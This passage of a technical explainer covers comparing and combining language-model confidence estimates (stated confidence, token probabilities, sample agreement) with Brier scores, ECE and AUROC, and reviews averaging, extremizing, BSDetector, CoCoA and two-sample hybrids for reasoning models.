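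When the answers have to differ, as in a comparison of two models, Yang and colleagues suggest reweighting the more accurate model's answers. To bring a model from 80% accuracy to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each wrong one 0.40/0.20 = 2. In some of their tests, this reversed more than half of the calibration rankings. But the method can penalize a well-calibrated model. If a model is right 80% of the time and always states 0.8, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2 after this reweighting. When comparing formats on a single model, it is simpler and safer to score the same answers.

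AUROC doesn't depend directly on accuracy, but it does depend on the questions. In Grimbly's tests, the AUROC of token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Randomly discarding right English answers until the accuracies matched would not change this gap on average. Keeping only the hardest English questions almost removed the gap, because confidence ranked those answers poorly too. So AUROC values from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable either.

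### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Score the same answers. Have the model answer each question once, and store the exact text. Then get every format's score for that text: ask for a confidence in it, read its token probabilities, count how many fresh samples match it, and compare it with the other stored answers. If one format fails on a question, leave the question out for all of them and report how many are missing. The number can be large. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini gave a readable confidence on only 3 of 50 competition math problems.

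2. Use the same grades. Choose the grading rule before looking at the scores, because the rule can favor a format. When Kim and Kang switched to exact matching, accuracy fell by about 11 points. In the bare context, this moved it closer to the token scores and further from the stated confidences, which changed the ECE gap by 0.181. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing the rule to suit a method can lift it into the top three. Random grading errors only add noise to AUROC, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), but errors that correlate with a confidence score distort the ranking. For example, some grading rules and some confidence scores both depend on the length of the answer. The paper recommends language models as graders, since they agreed best with human judgments.

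3. State the context. Give the full prompt for each score, including the model's chat template, and the point where the answer starts. For token scores, also explain how the token probabilities are combined, and for sampling, give the number of samples and the temperature. The context should be the one in which the score will later be used.

4. Report both calibration and discrimination. AUROC and the Brier score with its parts cover both. It also helps to report calibration again after recalibrating every format on a separate set of graded answers, since an advantage that disappears then was only one of scale. For GPT-4 on science questions, Tian and colleagues' advantage for stated confidence survived temperature scaling, with an ECE of 0.084 against 0.165. Pairwise scores can enter the calibration comparison only after this step. For selective accuracy, use stepwise interpolation.

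5. Compute intervals for the differences. In a paired bootstrap, one draws questions at random with replacement, computes both formats' metrics on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If a question appears in several versions, all of them should stay together in the draw, as in Grimbly's analysis. Small tests rarely settle anything. On 50 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports the highest rank correlation with correctness for sampling and the best selective accuracy for verbalized confidence, but all the differences were within wide intervals.

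6. Report the cost, counting input and output tokens. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, four samples cost about 4 times as much as a label alone, with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on lowered the relative cost of a stated confidence from 1.7 to 1.2, because the reasoning took up most of the tokens. If one format uses ten calls and another uses one, it is also worth testing the cheaper format with ten calls, for instance by averaging ten stated confidences.

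## The conditions under which an average is better calibrated

Averaging two formats is easy and needs no graded answers. The algebra of the Brier score guarantees part of the benefit, but not that the average beats the better format or is calibrated. The numbers in an average must estimate the same quantity, so the Suez numbers (0.95, 0.65 and 0.70) are all treated here as noisy estimates of the chance that "1869" is right.

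### What the Brier score guarantees

Suppose two formats give an answer the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The square of the average of two numbers equals the average of their squares minus a quarter of their squared difference. Applied to the errors p₁ − y and p₂ − y, this gives

((p₁ + p₂)/2 − y)² = ½(p₁ − y)² + ½(p₂ − y)² − (p₁ − p₂)²/4.

The left side is the average's Brier score on this answer, and the first two terms on the right are the mean of the two formats' scores. The last term doesn't contain y, so the gain is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. With the stated confidence of 0.95 and the token probability of 0.65, the gain is 0.30²/4 = 0.0225:

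| | Score if the answer is right | Score if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 alone | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.65 alone | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Mean of the two scores | 0.0625 | 0.6625 |
| Their average, 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives the 1994 version, which covers any number of forecasts. The average's score is the mean of the individual scores minus the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Averaging all three Suez numbers improves on the mean of their individual scores by 0.017.

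The average scores better than the mean of the two formats' scores, but in each column one format alone scores better than the average. This holds for any one answer on which the formats differ, because the average lies between the two estimates and the outcome is either 0 or 1. The average can beat both formats only over a set of answers, when each format is closer to the outcome on some of them.

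The identity also implies that the equal-weight average beats the better format over a set of answers only if the mean of (p₁ − p₂)² is more than twice the gap between the two Brier scores. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the gap between verbalized confidence and sampling was 0.024, so averaging the two would have beaten sampling alone only if their root-mean-square difference was more than √0.048, or about 0.22. Anyone with a set of graded answers can check this condition before averaging.

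### Shared errors

The formats differ most when their errors are unrelated. To see how this affects the average, let η be an answer's chance of being right, so that a format's error is p − η. Its bias b is its mean error over many answers, and its spread σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the two formats' errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of the average is

((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4.

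The first part is the squared bias of the average and the second is its variance. Suppose each format has a spread of 0.15 and a bias of 0.10, so its estimates are 10 points too high on average. One format alone has a squared error of 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325. The table shows how far averaging lowers that error. The last column is the limit as the number of equally good formats grows.

| Biases | Correlation | Two formats | Three formats | Limit |
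| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both +0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0303 | 0.0295 | 0.0280 |
| Both +0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0235 | 0.0205 | 0.0145 |
| +0.10 and −0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0135 | | |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding a second format removes only 7% of the squared error, and adding more formats would never bring the total reduction above 14%. The Brier score falls by a smaller percentage because it also includes η(1 − η), which no estimate can reduce. If every answer had a 70% chance of being right, adding the second format would lower the Brier score from 0.2425 to 0.2403.

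Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias, and stated confidences and token probabilities after reasoning both tend to be too high. Opposite biases cancel, which explains the low figure in the last row, but the cancellation may depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang's token scores were mostly too low with one prompt and always too high with another, so averaging them with an overconfident stated number could look well calibrated with the first prompt and badly overconfident with the second.

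Equal weights also need formats of similar quality. If both formats are unbiased and the worse one has k times the spread of the better one, the average beats the better format only when

k² + 2ρk < 3.

At an error correlation of 0.5, an equal-weight average improves on the better format only if the worse format's error spread is less than 1.30 times the better format's. The limit is 1.73 for independent errors and 1.11 at a correlation of 0.8. Unequal weights could still benefit from a noisier format, but choosing them well requires graded answers.

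Research on groups of models gives some idea of how large the correlation might be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlation may not explain all of that shortfall, since a majority vote also weights the weakest models as heavily as the best one. But if the errors had been independent, a vote of 15 reasonably accurate models would almost always have been right.

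*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the consequence as a floor on uncertainty. Beyond some point, adding models can't remove the uncertainty that comes from difficulties they share. The table's last column gives this limit.

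Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each of five models added to a team forecast of 113 events. They tested every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open-weight model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the others, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could largely replace each other. Because the study used 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals, the order of the models' contributions is more reliable than their sizes.

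Formats applied to one model have more in common than any two models do, because they all draw on the same weights and therefore on anything false the model has learned. An average can reduce only the errors specific to one format, such as a tendency to state 95%. The actual correlation between formats has to be measured.

The formula uses the correlation between errors, and calculating this requires some way of estimating how likely each kind of answer is to be right. A high correlation between the probabilities themselves is not a bad sign, since two perfect estimates would agree on every answer.

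### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Averaging forecasts can lower the Brier score but worsen calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if one forecast gets all the weight. Otherwise, the averaged probabilities are not extreme enough.

A short derivation for two forecasts shows why. For any forecast, consider the mean of p(p − y) over all the answers. If the forecast is calibrated, this mean is zero, because among the answers that get a probability of p, the share that are right is also p. If m is the average of p₁ and p₂, then on each answer

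m(m − y) = ½p₁(p₁ − y) + ½p₂(p₂ − y) − (p₁ − p₂)²/4.

When both forecasts are calibrated, the first two terms on the right average to zero, which leaves a negative number unless the forecasts are identical. If m were calibrated, the result would be zero, so m is not calibrated. The negative sign means that high values of m tend to be too low and low values too high. The quantity that lowers the Brier score, (p₁ − p₂)²/4, is also the amount by which averaging reduces confidence.

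In this example, half of the claims are true, and two forecasters each see a different signal that points the right way 80% of the time. The signals are independent given whether the claim is true. Each forecaster should give the claim a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the signal, which makes both perfectly calibrated. If both say 0.8, each signal gives odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the correct probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. The average is still 0.8. If the forecasters disagree, the correct probability and the average are both 0.5.

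| | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either forecast alone | 0.160 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.131 | 0.096 |
| Correct combination | 0.118 | 0 |

The average has a much better Brier score than either forecast because it separates the claims on which the signals agree from those on which they conflict. But it is badly calibrated, even though both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

If the individual estimates are overconfident, the same loss of confidence can improve calibration. Suppose two formats each assign 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.5 to the other half, but 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. Each format has an ECE of 0.10. If they disagree on half of the answers, the average is 0.9 for a quarter of all answers, 0.7 for half and 0.5 for the last quarter. The shares of right answers in these groups could be 90%, 70% and 50%, which is consistent with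 the 80% and 60% for each format and would make the average perfectly calibrated. If the formats always agreed, the average would be the same as each format's estimate and just as overconfident.

Averaging therefore improves calibration when the formats are overconfident and disagree by about the right amount. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasts that spread probability over a range of values, such as tomorrow's temperature. A linear average of these forecasts tends to be more spread out than its parts, which helps explain why it does well when the parts are too narrow. Averaging can't correct underconfident formats in the same way. If two formats both give 0.7 to a group of answers that are right 90% of the time, their average is also 0.7.

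*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) paired language models that had answered the same questions about future events, leaving out the strongest model in each group. The equal-weight average of each pair's forecasts had a better Brier score than both models in 66% of the 1,121 pairs, but a better ECE than both in only 42%.

Recalibrating the estimates before averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because Ranjan and Gneiting's result applies to estimates that are already calibrated. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) tested this on groups of image classifiers, using temperature scaling. The temperatures that best calibrated the averaged prediction were consistently lower than those that best calibrated the individual classifiers, because the average was less confident than they were. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025)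 describes avoiding this by choosing one shared temperature based on how well the group's prediction scores. When combining formats, the simplest equivalent is to recalibrate again after averaging.

For this last step, Ranjan and Gneiting propose the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. With both parameters set to 2, the function is 3x² − 2x³, which turns an average of 0.80 into 0.90, leaves 0.50 unchanged and turns 0.20 into 0.10. In practice, one fits the parameters to graded answers. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the method works whether or not the original forecasts are calibrated.

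### Linear and log-odds averages

The average so far is linear, which means the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. The alternative is to average the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. For the three Suez numbers, the log odds are 2.94, 0.62 and 0.85. Their mean is 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the linear average.

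The linear and log-odds averages differ because the log-odds scale is stretched near 0 and 1. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds as much log odds as going from 0.50 to 0.84. This can favor the log-odds average. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right, and two formats miss its log odds by 1.5 in opposite directions, giving 0.99 and 0.81. The log-odds average is 0.95, because the errors cancel on that scale. The linear average is 0.90, because probabilities have more room for error below 0.95 than above it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives this as one reason averages of many people's forecasts end up too close to 0.5, and notes that the median avoids the problem and the log-odds average arguably does too.

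The stretching is a disadvantage when a format gives extreme numbers for no good reason. Here is how the average of the three Suez estimates changes when only the stated confidence does:

| Stated confidence | Linear average | Log-odds average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1 |

A stated confidence of 1 has infinite log odds, so it overrides every other estimate in a log-odds average. This is common, since Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for most of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests. A log-odds average of the raw scores would give all of those answers a probability of 1. Capping each probability, for example at 0.99, avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Recalibrating each format first is better, because it would turn Gemini's 100 into about 0.79, its accuracy on those answers. The imaginary match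 and miss already keep sampling frequencies below 1.

Neither the linear average nor the log-odds average is always more accurate. In Peng and colleagues' pairs, the linear average had a better Brier score than both members 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the log-odds average. The linear average is safer for raw scores from an overconfident model. The two averages usually differ little once the scores are recalibrated, because few of the scores are then extreme.

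### When to extremize

The log-odds average doesn't solve the problem of the two independent signals either. Two forecasts of 0.80 have a log-odds average of 0.80, but the correct answer was 0.94. Extremizing corrects this by pushing the average away from the base rate, which here is the share of all answers that are right. If L̄ is the average log odds and L₀ is the log odds of the base rate, the extremized log odds are

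L₀ + a(L̄ − L₀),

where a is larger than 1. With a base rate of 0.5, L₀ is zero. For the two signals, a = 2 gives the correct 0.94. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain this as double counting. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts gives it twice the weight it should have relative to the evidence.

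The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasts share. An example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts have seen different flips, both heads, the correct combined probability is 3/4. If they saw the same flip, it is still 2/3, because the second expert adds no new information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says more generally that averaging suits overlapping evidence, while separate evidence should be added. But adding can overshoot even when the experts saw different flips. Doubling the log odds of 2/3 gives 4/5, more than the correct 3/4, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown coin.

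Asking one model in several formats is more like asking two experts who watched the same flip. If a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.8 in two formats, the second 0.8 mostly repeats the first measurement and adds little evidence about the canal. It may add some, since token scores contain some weak information that sampling frequency lacks. But there is no reason to start with a = 2, and without graded answers a = 1 is the natural default.

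Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasters who don't share all their information. In the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, one extremizing rule beat most alternatives on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters with partly overlapping information and shows that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt.

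Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when forecasts share information, there is less reason to extremize their average, and the best combination can even be closer to the base rate than the average is. They tested their method by combining several statistical and machine learning algorithms' forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the method moved the average toward the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. If a model is right on 80% of its questions, that base rate lies between the Suez estimates of 0.95 and 0.65, so a user should be wary of making their average more extreme.

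Extremizing away from 0.5 instead of the base rate can move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of an average forecast of 0.30 for rain where the base rate is 0.20. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the forecast, but the usual rule of extremizing from 0.5 would lower it. Models often face the opposite case. On a benchmark where 90% of answers are right, an average of 0.80 suggests that an answer is less likely than usual to be right. With a = 1.5, extremizing from 0.5 would raise the average to 0.89, while extremizing from the base rate would lower it to 0.73.

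### Telling new information from shrinkage

An average can be better calibrated than both of the estimates it combines, even if one of them contains no information. For example, suppose one format gives 0.9 to five of the ten invented answers from the discussion of scoring and 0.6 to the other five, while a second format gives 0.5 to all ten. The average is then 0.7 for the first five and 0.55 for the rest.

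| Scores | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First format: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| Second format: always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Average: 0.7 and 0.55 | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| First format after recalibration: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.71 |

The average has a better Brier score than either format and a lower ECE than the first. It improved on the first format only because the second made the first's overconfident estimates less extreme, and recalibrating the first format alone does this better. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the formats complement each other.

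The fair test is therefore to compare the average with a single format recalibrated on the same graded answers. One can split the answers in half and use the first half to fit a recalibration function for each format and for the average. The best single format should also be chosen using the first half, and the second half used for scoring. Without its own recalibration, a useful average could lose only because it is underconfident.

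This test separates the two invented examples. In the table above, the recalibrated average would be 0.8 and 0.4, the same as the first format's forecasts, so its Brier score would also be 0.200. With the two independent signals, recalibration can't lower either forecast's score below 0.160, but it lowers the average's from 0.131 to 0.118. The average still scores better than either forecast because the second signal adds information.

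AUROC is a quicker check. Shrinkage alone can't raise it, because shrinkage doesn't change how the answers are ranked. If the average ranks answers better than each of the estimates in it, on enough answers to rule out chance, then those estimates contain different information. If the average improves ECE but not AUROC, it has probably just lowered estimates that were too high.

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibration alone explains the gains from combining pairs of models. They recalibrated each weaker model separately by fitting a straight line to its log odds, a method called Platt scaling, and fitted the pairs' weights on the same training questions. The best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only 2 of 16 groups, so they conclude that recalibration alone doesn't explain the gains.

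However, the comparison favors the pairs. Peng and colleagues chose the best pair and the best single model by their scores on the test questions, from 1,121 pairs but only 190 recalibrated models. The best of many noisy scores probably owes something to luck, and more so when there are more candidates. Peng and colleagues also fitted the pairs' weights to the Brier score, the measure used in the test, but fitted the recalibration to a different measure.

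Some of the fitted weights also point to shrinkage. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with a weight of 0.23. These sum to 0.68, so when both models gave a probability of 0.90, the combination gave 0.61. In that group, linear combinations matched or beat the strongest single model in 27 of 28 pairs, while log-odds combinations did so in only 2. Weights that sum to less than 1 pull linear forecasts toward 0, but they can pull log-odds forecasts only toward 0.5, because the log-odds version had no constant term. If most of the events didn't happen, that difference alone could account for much of the linear version's success. For the best linear pair in a group of newer models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the weights sum to 1.03, which leaves almost no shrinkage.

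## Combining formats when no answers have been graded

Without graded answers, a user can't fit weights, recalibrate the scores or check which format works best. They can instead use a fixed rule, which is a formula with weights chosen in advance, usually after tests on other models and questions. Most published rules combine agreement among samples with a stated confidence or a token probability. Researchers have mainly tested how well these rules rank answers, so the combined scores are safer to use for ranking than as probabilities of being right.

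### Equal averages and weighted votes

The simplest rule is to average the estimates with equal weights. For the Suez answer, a stated confidence of 0.95 and a sampling frequency of 0.70 average to 0.825. Even with equal weights, one format can influence the ranking of answers more than the other. If a model's stated confidences run only from 0.90 to 1.00 while its sampling frequencies run from 0.30 to 1.00, the frequencies will determine most of the ranking.

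Xiong and colleagues proposed two other hybrids. In Avg-Conf, the model answers a question several times and states a confidence each time. An answer's score is the sum of the confidences stated with it, divided by the sum of all stated confidences. Suppose three of five samples give 1869, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and two give 1859, with 0.70 and 0.50. The score for 1869 is 2.80 / 4.00 = 0.70, compared with a plain frequency of 0.60.

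The division cancels overconfidence that inflates every number by the same factor, but it also discards the overall level of confidence. If all five samples are 1869, the score is 1, even if each stated confidence is only 0.30.

The other hybrid, Pair-Rank, uses prompts that ask for several guesses in order. It treats each list as a set of comparisons between answers and fits Bradley–Terry strengths that sum to 1. If 1869 comes before 1859 in four of five lists and there are no other guesses, the fitted strengths are 0.80 and 0.20. Xiong and colleagues treat the strengths as probabilities by assuming that each list is a series of random draws from the model's distribution over answers. But a model that always lists its best guess first isn't drawing at random. If such a model gives 1869 only a slightly higher probability than 1859, the fit still gives 1869 a probability of 1.

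Xiong and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-4 with five samples per question. These are averages over six tasks:

| Rule | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling frequency | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.115 | 0.669 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 |

Avg-Conf had the best AUROC on five of the six tasks, but on GSM8K math problems it scored 0.410, worse than guessing, while the plain frequency scored 0.844. A user without graded answers can't tell whether Avg-Conf will do as well on new questions as it did on the five tasks or as badly as it did on GSM8K. The paper reports an average ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, but the six values it lists average 0.115.

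The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes combining sampling with stated confidence as potentially helpful, since prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence. A rule in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidences the model stated for it. The rule's calibration depends on how well the model states its confidence. Training the model with CalibSFT, the paper's supervised method, lowered the rule's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.176 to 0.097 on math and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other tasks.

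### BSDetector

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which needs only the text of a model's replies. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question at a temperature of 0. This is the answer that the method scores.
2. The model answers five more times at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
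3. A small classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the first. The similarity of the two answers is 0.8 × (1 − that probability), plus 0.2 if they match exactly. The mean of the five similarities is the agreement score, O.
4. The model sees its first answer and chooses "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. A follow-up asks whether it is really sure and has it choose again. The mean of the two replies is the self-assessment, S.

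The final score is

C = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S.

Suppose four of the five new samples give 1869, with no chance of contradiction, and one gives 1859, with a contradiction probability of 0.9. The similarities are 1 for each of the first four and 0.08 for the last, so O is 0.816. If the model first chooses "correct" and then "not sure", S is 0.75, and C is 0.80. The process takes eight calls. The paper's text describes the effect of the 0.7 weight backwards. Raising it gives more weight to agreement and less to self-assessment.

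For GPT-3.5 on four sets of questions, BSDetector had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.708 for self-assessment alone and 0.651 for a simpler agreement score. These figures overstate the benefit of combining the two, because BSDetector sampled answers with step-by-step reasoning, while the simpler agreement score used samples without it. When Chen and Mueller removed the reasoning prompt from BSDetector, its average fell to 0.794. On GSM8K, only 47% of GPT-3.5's first answers were right. The samples with reasoning were probably more accurate, so BSDetector was partly comparing each first answer with better ones.

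The best choices also varied by task. On commonsense questions, BSDetector's AUROC was 0.769, but replacing its similarity measure with word overlap raised this to 0.857. Word overlap did worse on the other three question sets. Finding out which measure works better on a given set requires graded answers.

*UQLM* (2025) describes a software toolkit whose default ensemble still follows BSDetector, Chen and Mueller's combination of exact matching, contradiction and self-assessment. But the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from tests on 2023 models, and Chen and Mueller measured only AUROC, so a BSDetector score of 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

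### CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply a token score by the disagreement among samples. In one version, the token score is −ln p, where p is the whole-answer likelihood. Other versions use a length-normalized likelihood or the average entropy of the tokens. A separate model rates the similarity of each sample to the scored answer from 0 to 1, and the disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity. The result is

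uncertainty = (token uncertainty) × (disagreement).

If the Suez answer has a token probability of 0.65 and 30% of the samples disagree completely with it, its uncertainty is 0.431 × 0.30 = 0.13. A lower number means more confidence.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarization, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 on average for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding the worst answers first. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, using the length-normalized token score. The agreement column shows a separate measure, which compares all the samples with one another.

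| Model | Token score | Agreement | CoCoA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.381 | 0.406 | 0.454 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.494 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.456 | 0.483 | 0.523 |

Multiplying the token score by disagreement improved on the token score alone in 53 of 54 comparisons, which covered three models, three kinds of task, three token scores and two ways of choosing the answer. Adding the two terms worked less well. One likely reason is that the terms have different scales, so the one with the larger spread dominates the sum. Multiplying avoids this problem because rescaling a term changes every product by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

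Multiplying token uncertainty (1 minus the token probability) by disagreement may work badly for reasoning models, whose answer tokens often have probabilities near 1 after a chain of reasoning. Suppose a right answer has a token probability of 0.99 and a disagreement of 0.30, while a wrong answer to another question has a token probability of 0.999 and a disagreement of 0.70. The products are 0.0030 and 0.0007, so the wrong answer looks more certain. The tenfold difference in token uncertainty outweighs the roughly twofold difference in disagreement. Adding the two measures would rank these answers correctly.

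Vashurin and colleagues warn that the similarity measure may also miss small differences that matter in precise tasks such as math. For example, "The canal opened in 1859" and "The canal opened in 1869" are nearly identical as text, but only one is right.

A CoCoA score has no fixed upper limit and isn't a probability. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips the scores and rescales them to run from 0 to 1 across a dataset. As with rescaled Elo ratings, an answer's score then depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

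*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a more principled way to set the scale. It calibrates a score against agreement among samples instead of graded answers. For each question, it compares the model's answer with another sample and records whether they match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but pooling many questions gives the match rate at each level of the score. If 75% of answers that score about 0.9 match their extra sample, the method maps 0.9 to about 0.75. The calibrated score estimates how often the model would sample the same answer, which the paper distinguishes from the probability that the answer is right.

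### Two samples from a reasoning model

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the equal average on three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The 17 tasks covered math, other STEM subjects, and the humanities, which here included law and business. The models answered each question ten times and stated a confidence each time. Del and colleagues then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten samples to test how well the scores performed with fewer samples.

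For each set, they took the most common answer and computed three scores for it. Stated confidence is the mean of the confidences given with that answer, agreement is its share of the samples, and the hybrid is the equal average of the two. All three scores are for the same answer, so comparing them within each row of this table is fair. The figures are AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Domain | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Hybrid |
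| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Math | 5 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 0.868 |
| Math | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| STEM | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| STEM | 5 | 0.779 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
| STEM | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities | 5 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.764 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.713 in math, 0.738 in STEM and 0.685 in the humanities. Adding one more sample and using the hybrid raised these figures by 12.9, 6.4 and 6.4 points. In every domain, the hybrid with two samples had a higher average AUROC than either stated confidence or agreement with eight samples. The same was true on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions were AIME (a math competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and law.

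Agreement did worse than stated confidence on average in all three domains, the reverse of what Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with low and high reasoning effort and found that agreement was much less informative after long reasoning.

The hybrid works well with two samples because it in effect sorts answers by whether the samples match, then uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group. With two samples, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. A matching pair with a mean confidence of c therefore scores 0.5 + c/2, and a split pair scores 0.25 + c/2. A split pair can rank above a matching pair only if its mean confidence is more than 0.5 higher, which is rare because models seldom state low confidences. This also helps explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC over a wide range of weights,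 as long as both scores had some weight.

More samples still help, but the hybrid's lead over stated confidence alone and agreement alone tends to shrink. In math, its lead over stated confidence with the same number of samples fell from 10.8 points with two samples to 7.0 with eight. In STEM, it fell from 4.4 to 3.7. Its lead over agreement fell by more, for example from 13.6 points to 6.5 in STEM.

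Del and colleagues connect this to the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between stated confidence and agreement, which was low at first, rose with the number of samples, and was lower in math than in the other domains. The hybrid therefore helped most where the two rankings differed most. Averaging two scores that rank all the answers in the same order leaves that order unchanged, much as correlated errors limit the gain from averaging.

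Part of the rise in correlation probably comes from falling noise. Agreement between two samples is a very rough measure of how often the model gives an answer. With more samples, both scores become more stable, and any shared dependence on the question's difficulty shows up more clearly. Some of the noise that the hybrid reduces with two samples would average out with eight anyway. But in the humanities, the hybrid's lead over stated confidence barely changed (4.5 points with two samples and 4.4 with eight) even though the correlation rose, so correlation alone can't explain the size of the lead.

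The larger gain in math also depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the math average. With two samples, the hybrid's lead over stated confidence was 22.3 points on AIME. On the other two math tasks, which have more than 1,300 problems each, the lead averaged 5.1 points, close to the 4.4 for STEM. The confidence prompt also did poorly on math, with an AUROC of 0.694 in a separate one-sample comparison, compared with 0.732 for a plainer prompt. Del and colleagues suggest that reasoning models show the largest gains in math because their training focuses on it, but these results are only weak evidence for that.

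When no answers have been graded, taking two samples and an equal average is still a sensible default for ranking a reasoning model's answers. The study didn't test whether the scores were calibrated. For example, two matching answers with stated confidences of 0.95 get a score of 0.975, which may be far too high.

### Repeating one format

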